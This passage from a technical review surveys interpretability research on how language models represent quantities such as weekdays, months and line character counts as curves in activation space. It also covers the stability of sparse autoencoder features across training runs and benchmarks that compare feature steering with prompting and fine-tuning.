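Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them 49 weekday questions, such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is close to guessing, even though its dictionary contains both circles.

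For the two capable models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month token to a position on a circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. They made 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, these edits changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. On Mistral 7B, the researchers also placed the activation at other angles and distances from the centre, and the answer followed the angle.

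One version of the test used the plane that clustering had found in Mistral's layer 8 dictionary. The effect was measured as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The dictionary's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to layer 8 activations. When both were applied to layer 6, the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted circle gave 0.029, meaning the two answers scored about the same. The dictionary's plane therefore appears to work across neighbouring layers, although this result covers only one concept in one model.

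Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle at the token for the starting day or month, but found that the model gets the answer by adding numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

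Their main evidence comes from copying the part of the activation that holds the answer from one prompt to another at layer 18. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they copied it from a month question into an addition prompt, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. A circle for the answer appeared at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

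The two sets of results are compatible. The earlier edits averaged out everything except the circle, so they show that the circle holds enough information to identify the starting day, but not how later layers use that information. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so Mistral 7B might calculate differently.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* reproduces such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but casts doubt on this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as a phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push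 of the same size outside the circle's plane, along a direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours.

The study's test on web text also gave evidence against a continuous ring. Activations for the same day initially had a typical spread of 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting the shift that the surrounding text gives to all seven days reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. If only these clusters exist, the weekday circle fails the strict definition of irreducibility, though it scores well on the softened version.

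### The arrangement of a whole dictionary

Each circle involves a handful of features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in entire Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, from groups of four concepts up to the full set of directions.

At the smallest scale, *The Geometry of Concepts* looks for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form in word embeddings. It computes the differences between pairs of decoder directions and groups similar differences together, but finds mostly noise. It then examines the model's early-layer activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. These parallelograms are also poor, partly because the strongest direction of variation is word length. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", which distorts the vector from country to capital.

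Linear discriminant analysis removed the distractor directions, and the parallelograms became much clearer. The method keeps the directions in which labelled groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. It uses the labels of the relations it is meant to reveal, so we should expect some improvement from the method itself. The result is also about activations, so it does not show that decoder directions form parallelograms.

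At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. Using a layer 12 dictionary of about 16,000 features, they recorded which features fired in the same block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They used only these records to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes. The best measure of firing together was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. With two lobes, one responded mainly to code and mathematics and the other to English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

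The lobes also occupied different regions of the space of decoder directions. When features were grouped by direction and, separately, by which ones fire together, the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than chance. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat chance by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out a random arrangement, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of features even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance.

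Li and colleagues did not explain why lobes form. Word-list experiments by Prieto and colleagues suggest a possible reason, since correlations in text from both Wikipedia and OpenWebText also produced clusters of related words. Lobes may therefore partly reflect which subjects appear together in documents, regardless of how the model processes them.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the decoder directions vary along each of their principal components. These variances (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) fell roughly as a power law over the first 100 components, with a slope of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. On the fitted line, the hundredth component has about 11% of the first one's variance at layer 12, compared with about a third at the other two layers, so the variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions at the middle layer. Li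 and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compress information, but many arrangements of directions, curved or not, could give the same slopes.

### A different use of "manifold"

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, report that autoencoders represent concepts on "stratified manifolds". They chose the concepts, including weekdays, months and chemical elements, in advance and used published autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations, encoded them, and collected the feature activations for a batch of prompts in a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives a positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues), whose rank is the number of independent directions it contains.

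Positive semidefinite matrices divide into layers, or strata, one for each possible rank. As the noise increased, the rank varied by 57% in Pythia 70M, 141% in GPT-2 small and 142% in Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues take this as proof that the representations are stratified.

A point on their manifold summarises a batch of text, whereas a point on the weekday circle is the activation at one token. The strata exist regardless of the data, and noise would change the rank for almost any set of texts. These results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that a concept's activations lie on a curve.

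Their estimates of intrinsic dimension are closer to that question. They grouped the activations for each concept into clusters and estimated the dimension of each cluster. For weekdays, the average was 3.3 to 3.8 before encoding and 3.8 to 4.2 after, depending on the model. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so these clusters presumably include variation from the surrounding text.

### Features that change with the random seed

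The shape of one dictionary supports conclusions about a model only if another training run would produce a similar dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether it would by comparing autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

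The two runs shared 42% of their features for an MLP in Pythia 160M with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, and 30% for an MLP in Llama 3 8B with about 131,000. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Features without a match often had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a model contains a feature as a distinct unit.

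The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction is little indication that individual features have settled.

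Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they compared the spaces that features span. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature reappeared with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of autoencoder:

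| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and required the encoder directions to match as well. In TopK autoencoders, the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

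The unstable features occupied a smaller space than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main dimensions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often describe the same region with different sets of directions. But the region has more than 450 dimensions, and a random subspace that large would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be.

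A test of whether the explanation could work used synthetic data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty in nearly every run, but the features for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Bhalla and colleagues propose a related explanation, in which several tilings of the same manifold are equally good and different runs produce different ones. For a simple circle, this would cause little measured instability. If a run places four or more evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane, every direction in the plane lies within 45 degrees of one of them, so the similarity is at least 0.707, which passes the test. Differences in tiling could explain more of the instability for higher-dimensional manifolds, which take many more tiles to cover.

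Whether features reappear across training runs depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features reappeared, but their automatically generated labels could still score highly.

### Massive activations

Some models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These massive activations could distort any measurement based on variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan examined ten models and found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

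A TopK autoencoder can rebuild this direction with one aligned feature, or with many partly aligned features whose other parts cancel. Its training objective does not favour either solution, so each run learns a different set of features. These features make up about 1% of a dictionary, but removing one can disrupt the cancellation and do a lot of damage, which makes it look important. In the five worst-affected models, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This need not conflict with the finding that unstable features matter little, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, while this problem mainly affects the features ranked most important.

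Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore distort importance rankings but explain little of the overall dependence on the seed. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty avoided the problem because rebuilding the direction from partly aligned features requires larger activations, which increase the penalty.

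The dominant direction can also make reconstruction look much better than it is. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the rest unexplained. A dictionary that explains almost all the variance could still lack a small curve such as the weekday circle.

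These errors probably affect the geometric studies less. Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, one of the two least affected models, and weighted every decoder direction equally. Engels and colleagues used GPT-2, which is badly affected, with 97% of its variance along one direction. However, they chose their clusters by shape instead of importance, and they also found the day and month circles in Mistral 7B.

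## How features respond as a known quantity varies

Clustering decoder directions can turn up shapes that nobody can interpret, so researchers start with a quantity they can label, such as the year in a date. They run a model on many texts in which the quantity varies and record how strongly each feature activates. A plot of one feature's activation against the quantity is called a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. If a dictionary captures a manifold, a few features should have tuning curves that change smoothly over the whole range, whereas if it tiles the manifold, each feature's curve should rise and fall within its own part of the range.

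### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. It receives only tokens, which don't specify their length in characters, so it must learn to count characters. In one test prompt, lines could hold 50 characters and the last line was "element with atomic number 13, also called", which uses 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a matching prompt about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

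The main dataset is varied prose with its original newlines removed and new ones inserted to give line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places by the third line.

A linear probe, which estimates a number from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, recovered the character count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The probe would also succeed if the counts lay along a curve that winds steadily forwards, so this result doesn't show that a single direction encodes the count. The researchers also examined features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features span several layers, with a dictionary of 10 million features. They averaged each feature's activation at each count and found ten features with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters,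 and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widened as the count grew, and at most counts two features fired together.

To find the shape underlying these hills, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages traced a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components, so the curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an ambient dimension of about 6. The ten features alone reconstructed it closely, with slight kinks near each decoder direction. These features are active on different parts of the curve with moderate overlap, so this is tiling rather than capture, in which at most six features would account for the whole curve.

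The curve also ripples, much as Karkada and colleagues predicted for months and years. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a result of compression. Suppose each point on a circle should resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all other points. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions but impossible in five, and the best approximation keeps only the slowest waves. In the extreme case where each point should resemble only itself, two points an angle $\phi$ apart end up with a cosine similarity of

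$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\phi + 2\cos 2\phi}{5}$$

The similarity between two points on the curve falls from 1 to −0.25 when they are about 104 degrees apart, then rises to 0.20 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and they found it in the average activations, the probes and the decoder directions. Ringing matters for clustering because two features on the same curve can have positive, zero or negative similarity, depending on how far apart they are.

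Using six dimensions for one number lets a model arrange the counts along a curve, which can keep all the vectors about the same length and still separate neighbouring counts. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. Transformers also rescale each vector before a layer processes it, which squeezes the far end of a line together. The separation along the curve is imperfect, since probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

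Michaud and colleagues had worried that larger dictionaries would use ever more features to tile a curve more finely. Gurnee and colleagues found that features in dictionaries of different sizes covered very similar ranges of the character count, and they suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling. They did see some splitting among three features that all covered about 20 to 45 characters. One fired at all line widths, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. The result is reassuring for this curve, but the worry was mainly about manifolds of higher dimension.

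### From the count to the newline

The model builds its character count from the lengths of individual tokens, which are already present in its token embeddings. In layer 0, several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, estimate how far the line has progressed. Each counting head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then shifts to recent tokens, which gives a rough token count. It multiplies this by an average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The output of each layer 0 head lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

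The model must then compare the count with the line width, which it represents at the newline tokens on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that make this comparison by rotating one curve relative to the other. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by transforming both vectors and taking their dot product. If count $i$ and width $k$ lay on circles with an angle of $\omega$ per character, a rotation by $\varepsilon$ characters would give a score proportional to

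$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The attention score peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, for any line width, so the head attends to the newline just as the line nears its limit. If each number were stored in only one dimension, the dot product would just multiply the count by the width and would have no such peak. The extra dimensions therefore make this computation possible, in addition to helping pack the counts together.

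A single boundary head's response rises and then falls, so its output can be similar at two different distances. One head, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads that peak at different distances, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve on which all the distances are well separated. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance of this "characters remaining" curve.

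The last step compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. If $r$ characters remain and the next word needs $j$, a flat boundary at $r - j = 0$ separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary, fitted to averages, had an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the error comes from using the actual next word, which is not always the word Haiku predicted.

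### Interventions on the counting curve

These plots don't establish that the model uses the curve, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited it. They first set the activation's components in the character-count subspace to zero at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

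The second edit was more precise. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, on the last two tokens, and varied $c$ across the range. The probability of a newline changed with the substituted count, and editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the model's behaviour. A similar edit worked on the curve for characters remaining. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information in these subspaces, but weaker evidence about the features, since the edits used averages for labelled counts and no decoder directions.

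Gurnee and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to try to mislead the model. In a wider range of text, they found that some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", a string that marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, greatly reduced its probability from the initial 0.79. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

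Gurnee and colleagues needed the features to find the mechanism, even though the final explanation hardly uses them. They first tried using probes alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know to distinguish the line width from the character count. Reading the texts on which features fired did not show what each feature did, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines. Their roles became clear only on the synthetic data. Gurnee and colleagues say that describing a curve through many separate features adds a "complexity tax", which the geometric description removes. However, drawing the curve requires already knowing which quantity to vary.

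T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Larger models were not always better at predicting newlines. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of them correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia 410M and 77.9% for Gemma 2 9B. In the stronger models, the average activations again formed ordered curves, but the first three components held at least 94% of the variance, while Haiku's curve needed six for a similar share. The count was also easiest to read in later layers, from layer 3 to layer 18.

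T-Tech examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 and selected the features whose activation varied most with position in the line. In each model, the top 20 features peaked at positions spread across almost the whole line. One Llama feature peaked near character 62. Automatically generated labels often did not mention that these features track position. Features therefore also tile the character count in models other than Claude and in dictionaries other than crosscoders, but T-Tech did not test whether editing the curve changes what the open models write.

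### Five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B

Line breaking comes up constantly in training, so the features for it may be unusually tidy. Bhalla and colleagues examined a wider range of concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 features and were trained on 500 million tokens. The main analysis used only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance, as 16 of the 25 listed did.

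For most concepts, the activations came from the last token of a fixed sentence filled in with different values. The temperature sentence was "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", with 150 values. There were also 99 ages, 199 years and 420 combinations of weekday and clock time. For other concepts, such as formality and sentence length, the activations came from collections of real sentences.

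Bhalla and colleagues then ran the same reconstruction test on these dictionaries as on their synthetic ones, adding features one at a time and choosing at each step the decoder direction that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the ambient dimension, where it should stop under capture, and then levelled off. They conclude that these dictionaries are in the dilution regime, with each manifold spread over a large and partly redundant set of features.

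This conclusion is probably right overall, but the test may overstate the redundancy. Real curves can bend through more dimensions than their ideal shapes do, as the character-count curve does, so some of the extra features may describe that bending. Others may describe variation unrelated to the concept, such as the clock times in the weekday sentences. The published result is also an average over concepts and types of autoencoder, so one dictionary could still capture a particular concept well.

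Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves showing how the ten most important features of each dictionary responded to different years. In most dictionaries, some features responded to a particular last digit, and so fired on one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. This code is compact because ten last digits and about twenty decades are enough to identify all 199 years. Each last-digit feature covers many short stretches of the range, whereas each feature in line breaking covers one continuous stretch. The short stretches line up along one side of a helix if the helix makes one turn per decade.

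Llama 3.1's tokeniser may explain this code. It splits numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The first token identifies the decade and the second is the final digit, so features for the last digit could simply be responding to the current token. Testing a model that splits years differently, or testing years written out in words, would help to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the concept.

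The researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that best captures the weekday activations, including points where no real activation lies. They ran each point through an autoencoder and coloured it by the feature that fired most strongly. Different features dominated near different days. TopK autoencoders divided the space into regions by angle, while those with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines. The layout of the regions therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the language model.

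Bhalla and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with each other. The decoder directions matched poorly, which is consistent with the differences between training runs that Paulo and Belrose reported. Feature activations matched only slightly better on random text but matched well on the points of a single manifold. The researchers conclude that dictionaries share the geometry even when their features differ. But some agreement is unavoidable, because any two dictionaries that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve the distances between those points.

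### Grouping features by when they fire

If many features share a manifold, a researcher who does not know the concept in advance needs a way to find the whole group. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. It ignores how strongly a feature fires and records only $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ is on and $s_i = -1$ if it is off. It then assigns each pattern of on and off features a probability:

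$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

The number $h_i$, called a field, accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general. The number $J_{ij}$, called a coupling, measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. Its meaning is easier to see in the odds that feature $i$ is on, given the state of every other feature:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j$$

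When feature $j$ goes from off to on, $s_j$ rises by 2 and the log-odds of feature $i$ being on change by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.25 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coupling of −0.25 divides them by the same factor. A coupling of zero means that feature $j$ gives no further information about feature $i$ once the other features are known.

An ordinary correlation mixes direct and indirect links. Features for snow and skiing might fire in the same texts only because both are related to winter. If a third feature tracks winter, the Ising model can represent this pattern with couplings to that feature and leave the coupling between snow and skiing near zero. Features that fire almost everywhere get a large field and weak couplings, so they do not link unrelated groups.

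The signs of the couplings indicate how a group represents its manifold:

| Arrangement | Number of features | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the ambient dimension | mostly positive, as all fire together |
| Shattering | many more | mostly negative, as each excludes the others |
| Dilution | many more | a mixture of positive and negative |

Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by predicting each feature from all the others, because an exact fit would require a sum over every possible pattern. They add a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings, because 32,768 features form about 537 million pairs. A standard algorithm then divides the features into communities with strong positive or negative couplings. Negative couplings count because features that tile a curve belong together even though they rarely fire together. Finally, the researchers check whether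 each community's activations lie mostly in a few dimensions.

This last check is necessary because features can exclude each other without forming a curve. For example, features for French text and Chinese text would probably have a negative coupling, but no path of intermediate values connects the two languages. The method also has the most difficulty with dilution, where it is most needed because dilution is what the researchers found in Llama. Capture and shattering both produce clear communities, but the mixed couplings of dilution do not.

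They compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one fires given that the other does (conditional co-activation)
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with how often they would by chance
- their Ising coupling

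The test used three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) with three features for each. A good measure should give high values within each group of three and low values between groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most cleanly, while cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed to recover them. Since conditional co-activation is much simpler and did about as well, the test does not show that the Ising model's extra complexity is justified.

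The failure of cosine similarity seems to conflict with the work of Engels and colleagues, who found calendar circles by clustering decoder directions. One explanation is that they linked every pair of similar features and kept whole connected groups, so a chain of links can run all the way around a curve even if features on opposite sides are dissimilar. Three features per manifold may be too few to form such a chain, especially with ringing, which can make distant features on the same curve dissimilar.

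The way the features were chosen may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues used the same step-by-step selection as in their reconstruction test, that method would have favoured dissimilar directions, because a near-copy of a chosen direction explains little of the remaining variance. With only nine features and 36 pairs, the comparison shows that cosine similarity can miss related features, but not how often it does so in a whole dictionary.

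Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method without labels to a BatchTopK dictionary of about 33,000 features. The method recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already studied with labels. It also found a group they had not looked for, whose features track uncertainty in scientific writing, including measurement error and imprecision. They present this as an example of how the method can suggest new hypotheses. Whether the model uses this structure when it writes about uncertain results remains to be tested.

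The researchers call the recovery of manifolds from trained features "unreliable" because many features respond to several things at once, which blurs the pattern of co-activation. They consider grouping features after training the best tool available for now, but "a workaround, not a solution" until autoencoders treat geometric objects as basic units.

### Curves that come from the prompts or the analysis

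Another weakness of experiments with a labelled quantity is that the researcher chooses the values, their order and the surrounding text, so a smooth curve may partly reflect those choices. Principal component analysis can also produce misleading curves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a finding from neuroscience that the method produces wave-like components from almost any data that change smoothly, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting these components against each other gives loops and arcs.

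In T-Tech's results for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the counting curve appeared to make one turn about every 155 characters, close to the 150-character width T-Tech had chosen for every line. The models may have adapted to that width, or the analysis may have fitted about one turn to whatever range it received. Wrapping the text at several widths would help distinguish these explanations.

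Gurnee and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem. Their text varied in both content and width, the ringing also appears in similarities that do not depend on a plot, and their edits changed the model's predictions. Their ten tuning curves are less independent evidence, because they selected the features for having smooth profiles. Bhalla and colleagues also changed Llama's answers by moving between centroids, which shows that the activations carry the concept but not that the features divide it up in any particular way.

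A prompt can also impose a new geometry on a model's activations. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one beginning Wednesday, Monday. They averaged the activations for each day at the last token of the prompt, then compared the distances between these averages with the distances between days in the new order and in the usual one. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. When the prompt arranged the same days in a tree, the averages separated by level in the tree and the ring disappeared. When they replaced one day's activation with that of a second day, the model gave the second day's successor in the new order, so the model was using the new order.

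A curve found with one template at one token describes the model's state in that setting, and another setting may give a different curve. These results do not mean, however, that a neutral sentence creates the weekday circle. The sentences Bhalla and colleagues used gave no order for the days, and the model they studied, Llama 3.1 8B, did not form the imposed arrangement when David and Fomin tested it. In Gemma, the activation at the day's own token still followed the usual order, and the new order appeared only later in the sentence.

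Numbers that are close in value often look alike as text, so the effects of value and text are hard to separate. To distinguish them, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compared the distances between number representations with several possible explanations. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. Size mattered more than length, but a tuning curve for ages or years could still reflect both.

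How researchers select units can also determine which tuning curves they find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched 17 models for individual neurons tuned to numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell. When they used a criterion that also allowed a peak in the middle, they found hundreds or thousands of neurons with hill-shaped tuning curves in every model. They then tested whether these neurons responded in the same way to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two tuning curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so the tuning depended partly on the number itself and partly on how it was written. The same test on autoencoder features for years would help show how much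 of their last-digit pattern depends on the written digits.

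## Benchmarks of steering with single features

A feature can respond cleanly to a concept in the text a model reads even if steering with it has little effect on the text the model writes. Golden Gate Claude was one hand-picked success. Measuring how often single features work requires testing many concepts, scoring them all the same way, and comparing the results with other methods of producing the same effect.

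### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of putting a named concept into the answers of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with automatically generated labels. Each concept is therefore the label of a Gemma Scope feature, and steering with the autoencoder means adding that feature's decoder direction.

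The main competitors were:

- prompting, in which another language model writes a prompt that tells the model to include the concept
- fine-tuning, either of all the model's weights or through small trained additions to the weights (LoRA) or to the activations (LoReFT)
- difference-in-means, which adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it
- ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction per concept both to detect it and to steer with it

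All of these methods except prompting learn from 144 example texts per concept, half of which express the concept. The feature comes with only a label.

Each steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five to score it. A language model acting as judge gave every response a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

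$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c}+\dfrac{1}{i}+\dfrac{1}{f}}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0$$

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later reused the benchmark, give examples of the scoring. When they clamped a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so the score was 0. With a feature for posters, the model kept mentioning posters in a concert review, which was rated 1 on all three and scored 1. An ordinary average would have given both responses a 1. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against heavy drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 1.5.

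| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
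| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |

A response scores at least 1 if none of its ratings is zero, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six feature-steered responses even minimally included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed readable. Prompting also improved substantially with the larger model, while feature steering did not, so the gap may be even wider in stronger models.

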